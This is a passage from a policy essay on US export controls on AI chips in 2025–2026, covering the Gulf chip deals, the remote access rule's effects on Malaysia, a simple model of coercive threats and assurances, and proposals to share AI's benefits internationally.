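On 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Norway, could buy chips with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, still could not buy them. Nearly all other countries, including Malaysia and the Gulf states, were in the middle tier.

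Each country in the middle tier had a quota of about 790 million units of total processing performance through the end of 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s or H200s, which have the same score. BIS would presume approval until the quota ran out and refuse applications after that. A government could double its quota by signing a security arrangement with Washington, and a buyer ordering up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not need a licence.

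Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce it, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS promised a replacement, which came eighteen months later. The law firm notes that until then it was unclear whether parts of the old rule that restated earlier guidance still applied.

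Most governments in the middle tier were glad to see the quotas go, so it would be odd to call their removal a broken promise. But those governments also lost a known limit they could plan around.

### The Gulf agreements

Two days after BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, Trump announced an AI agreement with the UAE in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary version would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there. The rule would have allowed the UAE at most 100,000 H100s over three years.

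In return, the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion. Nvidia announced it would sell several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a new Saudi state company, starting with 18,000 Blackwells.

Access under these agreements was also transactional, but the buyers' governments paid with investment, rather than the seller giving up a share of its revenue. The chips did not follow quickly. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS issued the first licences under the UAE agreement only after the Emiratis made firm plans for matching investments, and that these licences did not cover G42. The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain on 19 November, six months after the announcements, while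 the Saudi crown prince was on a visit to Washington in which he raised his country's investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. Each company could buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Humain's approval was nearly twice the first order announced in May, while G42's was about a third of the yearly share that Reuters had described. G42's approval alone still exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for the whole UAE, because a GB300 has more than twice the processing performance of an H100. The US government approved a large volume of chips, but it did so late and kept control of the timing.

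If American companies run most of the data centres in Abu Dhabi, they will lobby Washington to keep supplying chips to the UAE. China's access lacked this support. But the law still leaves the decision to officials. According to Holland & Knight, the remote access rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE, except in deals that involve only certain preapproved entities.

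### The American AI exports programme

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI. Groups of companies would propose packages of chips, servers, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government would support the packages it chose with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The programme was meant to get other countries to build on American technology before they built on China's.

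The order gave foreign buyers no right to the chips. Every package still had to comply with export controls, so BIS could change the terms for the hardware after a country had chosen an American system with American government financing. The remote access rule made it harder to sell American technology in five promising markets, but when BIS (2026) announced the rule, it repeated that the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes".

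### How the remote access rule works

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS collects comments. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Trump acknowledged tension between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation for smuggling, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

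Suppliers now need a licence to send Nvidia servers to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips more likely than in most places to reach prohibited users. Officials will judge applications case by case, considering how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS (National Law Review, 2026). If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the supplier can instead send BIS monthly reports on its shipments.

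The supplier must also find out who will use the servers. Under this part of the rule, it needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any foreign country provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is roughly 750 H100s or H200s, according to Investing News Network (2026). Five of Nvidia's newer NVL72 Blackwell systems would exceed the limit.

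BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between buildings. A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by not asking who the customers are. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that American ownership does not exempt a company from this rule, because the exemption for US companies covers only the five-country licence. There is an exception for computing power used only to recommend products or content, as on shopping and social media sites.

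Applications to serve Chinese customers get case-by-case review, so a Malaysian data centre that wants to rent flagship Blackwells to a Chinese company does not face the presumption of denial that the company would face if it tried to buy them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes both policies but does not comment on the difference.

The rule also applies to chips already installed. If the Johor company later takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats this as a new transfer that needs permission. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Buyers can usually keep using installed chips after a cut-off. The Johor company's chips will also keep running, but it may not be allowed to use them for the customers it bought them to serve.

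BIS deleted the Diffusion Rule's tiers and its exemption for small orders in the same document. The new limit on Chinese customers is less than half what that exemption allowed. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. An earlier press report had also named Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). If that report was accurate, officials were considering extra restrictions on Norway, which had been in the top tier less than two years before.

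### Nvidia's pause and the blacklisting of Megaspeed

Within about a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Financial Times first reported this, and CNA republished the story as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. An executive at a cloud company complained of "no guidance on execution" and said nobody knew how to apply for the licence while the 90 days were running. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore company that had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance.

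US-owned operators appeared to be exempt from the pause, according to Investing News Network, which cites one source as calling it a stopgap until Washington explained how to get licences. The Financial Times's sources said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was checking whether its partners in the region met American requirements and expected shipments to resume after that. As with the H200, the government had left a legal route open and Nvidia had stopped using it, but this time the new rule was plainly the cause.

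On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist. American companies now need a licence to sell to them, which BIS will refuse by default. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* notes that the department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. By then Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

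Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticised the H200 licences, argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would do almost nothing, because the Commerce Department had left out a designation that extends a blacklisting to goods made abroad with American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* seems right that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the gap matters mainly for weaker ones.

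The department also blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Earlier in the year, BIS had licensed chip sales to Alibaba itself.

### The terms Malaysia faced

The table shows the terms for a Malaysian-owned data centre that wanted Nvidia's best chips.

| Date | Terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
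| Before 15 January 2025 | No licence | In force |
| 15 January 2025 | National quota of about 50,000 H100s to the end of 2027, with small orders exempt | BIS never enforced it |
| 13 May 2025 | No licence, until BIS writes a replacement | Lasted eighteen months |
| 19 November 2026 | A licence, with case-by-case review and no stated quota | In force |
| Late November 2026 | The same | Nvidia paused server shipments |
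| 17 February 2027 | A licence to go on serving large Chinese customers | Deadline for existing operators |

Washington officially changed the terms three times in 22 months, but in practice a Malaysian operator without Chinese owners could buy freely until 19 November 2026. Its access was much steadier than China's access to the H20. However, a data centre takes a year or more to build and many years to earn back its cost. An operator that started building after the Diffusion Rule collapsed might have been about to order its servers when the new rule arrived.

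There had been warnings, including a Bloomberg report in July 2025 that the Commerce Department was drafting a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand. That month Malaysia began requiring its own permits to export or tranship American AI chips. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates rules of this kind to July 2026, which may be a further tightening or an error. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement that committed it to align with American export controls.

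Malaysia had a lot at stake, because data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the total, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A source who had managed a data centre project in Malaysia told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports a milder forecast from the bank CIMB. In the bank's worst case, six months of disruption and the postponement of a quarter of current construction would lower Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points.

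Malaysia's government chose to go along with Washington. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", and the trade ministry had data centres told not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. But on 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers, explaining that "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Malaysia could hardly enforce American restrictions without that information. His admission also helps Washington's case, since Malaysia can't vouch for where the chips end up if it doesn't know who imports them.

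### Does closing a loophole break a promise?

BIS defends the rule on the grounds that Chinese companies were renting chips they were forbidden to buy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote data centres supply about 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Loizos, in *Nvidia hits pause on chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. On this view, letting Malaysia buy chips never meant promising that Malaysian companies could rent them to ByteDance. A partner that keeps its chips away from Chinese customers has therefore lost nothing, and Washington can repeatedly tighten the rules against diversion without breaking its word.

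I would be wrong to dismiss this as an excuse.

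## Did selling the chips weaken US threats?

Malaysia's government agreed to follow the remote access rule, presumably because it expected compliant countries to get Nvidia's chips more easily than defiant ones. A threat depends on that difference in treatment, and a short formula gives how large the difference has to be.

### When does a threat work?

Let C be the cost of the punishment to the target, and K the cost of doing what the threatener demands. Let p be the chance of punishment if the target defies, and q the chance if it complies. A target that defies can expect to lose pC. A target that complies loses K for certain and can still expect to lose qC. Complying is therefore cheaper when

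C(p − q) > K

Suppose the punishment would cost 100 and complying would cost 40.

| Chance of punishment after defiance (p) | Chance after compliance (q) | 100 × (p − q) | Does the target comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 80 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A ban that nobody can ever lift makes punishment certain, so it offers no reward for complying. With these costs, the gap between the two chances has to be more than 0.4.

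A government can weaken its own threat by letting targets learn that they can defy it and escape punishment, which lowers p, or by punishing targets that complied, which raises q. A smaller punishment also weakens the threat. If C drops to 50, even p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 are not enough, because 50 × 0.8 is only 40.

Being able to lift a ban doesn't create leverage by itself. Suppose Washington relaxes a permanent chip ban because Nvidia lobbies and pays, and the chance that the ban applies falls from 1 to 0.5 whether or not Beijing does what Washington wants. The ban is now weaker, and Beijing has no more reason to comply than before, because the relief never depended on anything Beijing did.

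### Denying chips or bargaining with them

Many opponents of the H200 sales simply wanted to keep the chips out of China, and a permanent ban suits that aim. Democratic senators warned that the chips would make Chinese weapons deadlier and Chinese cyberattacks more effective, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *ترامب يعطي الضوء الأخضر لتصدير رقائق إنفيديا إلى الصين* (2025).

Critics also complained about credibility. If national security was "up for sale", as Meeks put it, other governments might treat the next limit as negotiable. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) raised the milder question of how far Trump would go "to steady ties with Xi Jinping". Chris McGuire, who had criticised the H200 licences, called the remote access rule "the first good-faith effort to actually close loopholes" in a year and a half, according to Republic World's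 *US Tightens AI Chip Export Rules Ahead Of Trump-Xi Meeting*.

Defenders of the sales replied that a president who cannot relax export controls has nothing to bargain with. Sacks took this view when he endorsed the complaint that Mast's bill "handicaps" Trump in dealing with China. Lutnick and Bessent had made a similar case for selling the H20. In July 2025 Lutnick told reporters that resuming sales was part of an agreement with China over rare earth magnets, and Bessent described the H20 controls as a bargaining chip in the trade talks.

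The formula partly supports defenders of the sales, but their argument also requires a US demand that Beijing could meet. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he said it would benefit American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported. He didn't say what China had done to earn the chips or what it would have to do to keep them.

Trump reserved the Blackwell and Rubin chips for American customers, and at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 he still seemed keen to separate the most sophisticated chips from lesser ones, according to NDTV. In principle, this would let Washington deny China the best chips while bargaining with the rest. But Beijing was keeping most of the H200s out, and its own customs officers had been turning them away, so a US threat to withhold them carried little weight.

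### China's minerals and the October 2025 truce

China had a stronger bargaining tool in its minerals. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors and military equipment. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements, metals used in powerful magnets and chipmaking.

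Suppliers to American carmakers faced shortages within weeks. Analysts cited in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* (2026) thought the shortages had helped get Trump to negotiate.

If Lutnick was right about the magnets, the H20's return that summer was partly a response to Chinese pressure. But China's Commerce Ministry denied having asked for it, and Huang had also been lobbying for it. It isn't clear from the public record how much each mattered. The calm that followed was short, however much the H20's return contributed to it.

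On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company at least half owned by them. Until then, a blacklisted Chinese company could often keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS would add stakes together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one blacklisted firm and 20% by another (The National Law Review, *BIS’s 50% Rule*, 2026).

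Ten days later China widened its own controls. It added five more rare earth elements and began requiring licences for materials used to make advanced chips. It also claimed authority over foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of their value, even when no Chinese company took part in the sale. Tom's Hardware's *China’s new rare-earth curbs target chipmaking industry in retaliation to US restrictions* notes that this closely copied the American approach to chips. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

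Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The main terms below come from a White House fact sheet, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025), and a Chinese Commerce Ministry document, as described in Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*.

| Subject | What the United States gave up | What China gave up |
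|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The subsidiaries rule, for a year | The October controls, for a year, with easier licences for rare earths and other minerals |
| Tariffs and port fees | The threatened 100% tariff, half of a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl, and port fees on Chinese shipping for a year | Its countermeasures against ships linked to the United States |
| Companies and farm trade | Nothing listed | Its investigations of American chip companies, plus a pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years |

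These terms include no chip sale. According to Euro2day, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed semiconductors, though not the most advanced chips, and that Nvidia would talk to China about exports. The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025) reported that China suspended its October controls on 7 November and its ban on the three metals two days later. China had therefore carried out much of its side before Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December. He may have promised Xi something in private, but there is no public evidence that he offered the H200 in exchange for the truce.

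The link between the minerals and the subsidiaries rule is much clearer. Washington suspended the rule in exchange for China's suspension of its rare earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). This is the best evidence for the critics' argument about credibility, although the exchange didn't involve chip sales. BIS had issued a security rule, China had retaliated, and within six weeks Washington had suspended the rule. An outside government would lower its estimate of p, the chance that Washington keeps punishing those who defy it.

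A defender could answer that China backed down as well. It suspended both the controls it had just added and its December 2024 export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. By mid-November 2025 Washington had put its new rule on hold, but it had better access to Chinese minerals than in September.

### What happened to the subsidiaries rule?

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 23 September Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027, but for more than a month companies did not know whether this covered the rule, as The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explained. In early November, days before the deadline, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January.

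BIS has neither repealed nor revised the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), so the rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring note that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension. BIS also put off considering public comments on the rule. Exporters therefore have to prepare for a security measure whose start date depends on trade talks.

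This makes the subsidiaries rule a better bargaining tool than the H200. Beijing knows what the penalty is and when it will return, and has a fair idea of what it must do to postpone it. But using the rule as leverage has meant suspending it, which has left blacklisted companies free for 13 months to use a route that BIS considered worth closing.

### Chip controls at the 2026 summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the first two meetings as bodies to manage trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks and the extension of the truce, but again does not mention chip sales among them.

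The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reported that, after the September summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the American side had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security issues". This is the denial view, and it is reasonable. However, Bessent had announced two days earlier that the United States was extending the truce that had put the subsidiaries rule on hold. A rule about blacklisted companies is presumably a national security issue, so Washington was still trading at least one such control. Beijing therefore has no obvious way to know in advance which controls Washington will negotiate over.

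Beijing also seemed less bothered by the controls than it used to be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that Xi had regularly raised export controls with Biden, and Chan attributed the change to China's growing confidence in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, which would mean China had less to lose from being cut off.

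Some defenders of the sales hoped they would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Washington licensed the H200 in 2026, but Beijing limited purchases, and foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market was still set to fall. Six days after the Busan truce, China had already issued guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). In December 2025, it began requiring chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when they add capacity.

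China also strengthened its own threats during the truce. New regulations in April 2026 let officials punish foreign companies that shift supply chains away from China. The consultant Joe Mazur described the logic to NDTV as "if you want peace, prepare for war". In June, after the Pentagon added more Chinese companies to its military list, Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to ten American organisations, including the rare earth producer MP Materials. Analysts thought the ban was largely symbolic, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Китай запровадив суворі експортні обмеження проти найбільших американських компаній*.

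### The new chip rule before the Shenzhen summit

By November 2026 the truce rested on a "tacit understanding" that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting its minerals (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). American officials were already complaining that magnets were arriving too slowly, and Bessent and Greer raised this with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in a video call that month.

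On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, BIS issued the remote access rule. It was a serious setback for China. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Washington could have used the rule to seek faster magnet shipments by threatening to issue it, then holding it back once deliveries improved. Instead, BIS issued the rule and said it was meant to stop companies from getting around existing limits.

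That makes sense if the aim is denial, but it looks terrible to Beijing as part of a bargain, because sending the magnets faster would not obviously have prevented or ended the rule. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said it "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". Washington may never have agreed to such a limit, and nobody has published a text showing that it did. Still, if Chinese officials thought they had a deal, the rule would have raised q, their estimate of the chance of being punished even if they complied.

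It was also hard for outsiders to tell whether the rule was a bargaining move, a settled policy or the result of a cabinet quarrel, and Beijing would want to respond differently to each. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, noted that Trump often makes punitive technology threats before meetings with Beijing. It also described the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after accusations that it had ignored smuggling. According to Republic World, which relayed CNN's reporting, Bessent, Rubio and Greer had pushed for the rule while the Commerce Department resisted. Trump said of Bessent and Lutnick that one wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted "a blow-up".

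China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November that "if the US persists, China will take countermeasures", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The American rule took effect two days later anyway. On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, so it kept the minerals out of the dispute, at least at first.

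China conceded little by extending the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension lasts only two months and that China's general licensing requirements remain. The day after China announced the extension, the United States unveiled plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. China replied that it reserved the right to respond.

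Analysts mostly attributed China's patience to fear of something worse. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". This gives some support to the defenders of flexible controls, since Beijing apparently thought good behaviour might still spare it further restrictions.

It is poor evidence for the chip sales, though, because Nvidia had announced on 17 November that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China, and Beijing still extended the minerals reprieve a week later. So the H200 probably did little to strengthen or weaken American threats against China. Beijing had stronger evidence for judging those threats. Washington had shelved the subsidiaries rule when China retaliated, and had tightened chip controls when China believed it was keeping its side of a bargain. If those two episodes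 moved p from 0.9 to 0.5 and q from 0.1 to 0.3, the threat in the table would stop working, though nobody can measure the real values.

Trump gave Beijing another reason for doubt that week when he said of rare earths that "everything that we need we'll have in 10 months", according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. That may well be too optimistic, but if Beijing believes the forecast, it should expect Washington to need a truce much less by the end of 2027. This is the kind of commitment problem Fearon described.

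### Research on assurances

Political scientists have studied threats far more than the accompanying assurances that a target will be left alone if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that this neglect helps explain why the United States so often fails to coerce weaker countries. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, because a strong state can easily make another demand. A powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its agreements and leaving compliant targets alone.

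They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans. Each person read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan and threatened to pressure nearby American forces if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region. They also varied whether respondents read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or had since made further demands of Vietnam.

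People who read that China had kept the agreement were about 13% less willing to resist its new demand. They had more faith that China would stop if it got its way, but their belief in its threat did not measurably change. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the assurance that China would stop less believable. The effect on the threat was about twice as large, so greater power still made people more willing to give in.

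The experiment is limited evidence of how Beijing thinks. Its respondents were members of the public reacting to an invented history, and they were judging China's promises, while Chinese officials have to judge America's. But the result counts against the idea that a government must look unpredictable to be feared, because a record of keeping agreements did not make China's threats less credible in the experiment.

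By this standard, Washington did relatively well on the H200 policy, since it kept allowing roughly what Trump had told Xi it would. The remote access rule and the tariff plan look more like Washington's return to Vietnam with further demands. Cebul and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that assurances matter most when the next dispute is likely to resemble the present one. Chip disputes fit that description, because the same question comes up with each new generation of chips.

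In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that even severe and believable threats can fail when the target expects to suffer either way, and that assurances helped produce the Iranian agreement. The Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, so Iran could see which sanctions would end if it accepted limits. A single case can show how assurance works but not how often it decides the outcome. Trump also took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, which probably made the next American negotiator's job harder.

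American officials have mixed up their demands on chips, linking the export controls at various times to supercomputers, smuggling, magnets and payments from Nvidia. Even a Chinese government that wanted to comply would struggle to work out what would end the controls.

Threats can still work when assurances are poor. Kydd and McManus built a mathematical model of disputes that could end in war in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*. They found that threats are widely useful for getting a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when the two sides would otherwise fight. Washington and Beijing both seem to prefer a shaky truce to another trade war, so each may be able to win small concessions from the other without much trust. A two-month extension is about what one would expect from such a relationship.

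A president can also sincerely promise to withhold a penalty and then lose control of it. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration tried to keep its nuclear dispute with South Africa separate from apartheid. Congress then passed sweeping sanctions over apartheid, so South Africa's leaders could expect little relief from conceding on nuclear weapons alone. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has two years left in office, and the truce expires on 10 January 2027, within days of a new Congress taking office. That Congress may take decisions about the chip controls away from him.

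## What does the record say about a promise to share AI benefits later?

The truce between Washington and Beijing runs for a few months at a time, so each side soon learns whether the other is keeping it, but a promise to share AI benefits later might take years to test.

### Proposals to lead first and share afterwards

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made a well-known proposal of this kind in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark quotes the key passage to attack it. Amodei describes a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to countries that backed its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better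 to stop competing "in order to receive all the benefits and not fight a superior foe".

Those benefits might be enormous. Amodei recalls in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay suggested AI could bring great advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. But the passage gives no amounts or dates, and the coalition would presumably decide who qualified. The plan includes keeping chips from China, so an American chip ban would be consistent with it. China would lose access to the chips immediately, and its officials would have to trust the people imposing the ban to share the benefits later.

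Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, replies that if the West follows this strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will neglect safety. He worries mainly that nobody knows how to control the AI that would win such a race. But he is also, in effect, predicting that a promise to share AI's benefits later won't keep China from racing.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a more detailed bargain with three commitments. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash, and O'Keefe wants them to take the lead in deciding what would be worth having.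 Because members would share benefits partly in return for accepting the safety rules, the sharing would have to start fairly early.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also proposes chips as the incentive. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and only certified countries could import the best chips. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, and the benefits would be "widely shared". A country could read the standard in advance and work towards it, which buyers of the H20 could not do.

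Other proposals mostly list options. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* covers sharing the resources needed to build AI, paying for development aid out of AI-driven growth, and an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concentrates on benefits the United States could probably share without losing its lead. It excludes unmonitored access to the best American models but includes a role in the leader's decisions about how to develop the next ones.

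Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* describes both "sharing" and "benefits" as nebulous and contested. An AI leader that has promised to share "the benefits" can hand over almost anything and claim to have kept its word.

### Has Washington ever promised this?

No US government appears to have promised to secure a lead in AI and then share the benefits. The nearest statements were weaker. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored a nonbinding UN General Assembly resolution that encouraged countries to help poorer ones benefit from AI. That September the State Department announced a partnership with AI companies, worth just over $100 million, to widen access to AI in developing countries. Trump's AI exports programme of July 2025 is a sales campaign that helps foreigners buy American systems.

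Trump has made one remark that resembles a promise to lead first and share later. In November 2026, he suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). His term ends in January 2029, so a successor would be in office for most of the period when those sales might begin.

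The chip sales are evidence of how Washington handles access to AI, but they did not break a pledge to share it.

Nuclear power is a closer precedent. O'Keefe took his title from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to promote peaceful uses of a technology in which the United States led. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station for thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that contained American heavy water. In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring buyers of American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, American deliveries stopped in the early 1980s, and France took over as supplier.

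India had given the United States a serious reason to reconsider, but Congress still overrode a written thirty-year promise by statute less than twenty years after it was made. O'Keefe says some people in poorer countries feel that nuclear benefit-sharing never lived up to its aspirations.

### From chip sales to a sharing promise

Anyone who doubts a future sharing promise because of the chip record is relying on four claims:

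- Washington often changes who may buy its chips, or on what terms.
- It does so for lasting reasons, which will still apply when the promise falls due.
- It would treat shared benefits in much the same way as chip sales.
- Other governments remember such conduct and act on it.

The first claim is right but needs a qualification. The Trump administration officially changed the terms five times by early December 2026, counting the H20, the H200 and the rules for Malaysia. Three of those changes loosened access. The other two, the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 and the remote access rule of November 2026, restricted it, and they matter most to a country that fears being cut off.

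There is decent evidence that the frequent changes to US chip controls have lasting causes. They did not start with Trump, since Joe Biden's government also rewrote the controls in October 2023 and again in its last week. The haggling over percentages may be specific to Trump, but chips improve quickly and the law lets officials change export rules overnight, and both will probably still be true under the next president.

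The other two claims are harder to test.

### Do governments learn from each other's records?

Most of the research is about reputations for resolve (willingness to stand firm or fight) rather than for keeping promises. It is still the best evidence on whether governments learn from one another's past conduct.

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) argues that a government that backs down rarely gets a reputation for weakness with its rivals. Mercer studied what leaders concluded about one another after three crises before the First World War, over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Morocco again in 1911. Drawing on psychology, he argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. A government is pleased when its rival backs down, so it attributes the retreat to circumstances.

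Beijing might take the H20 ban as proof of what Washington is like, but credit the H200 licences to Huawei's progress or Jensen Huang's lobbying. If so, the chip record would hurt the credibility of an American promise more than a simple count of bans and licences suggests.

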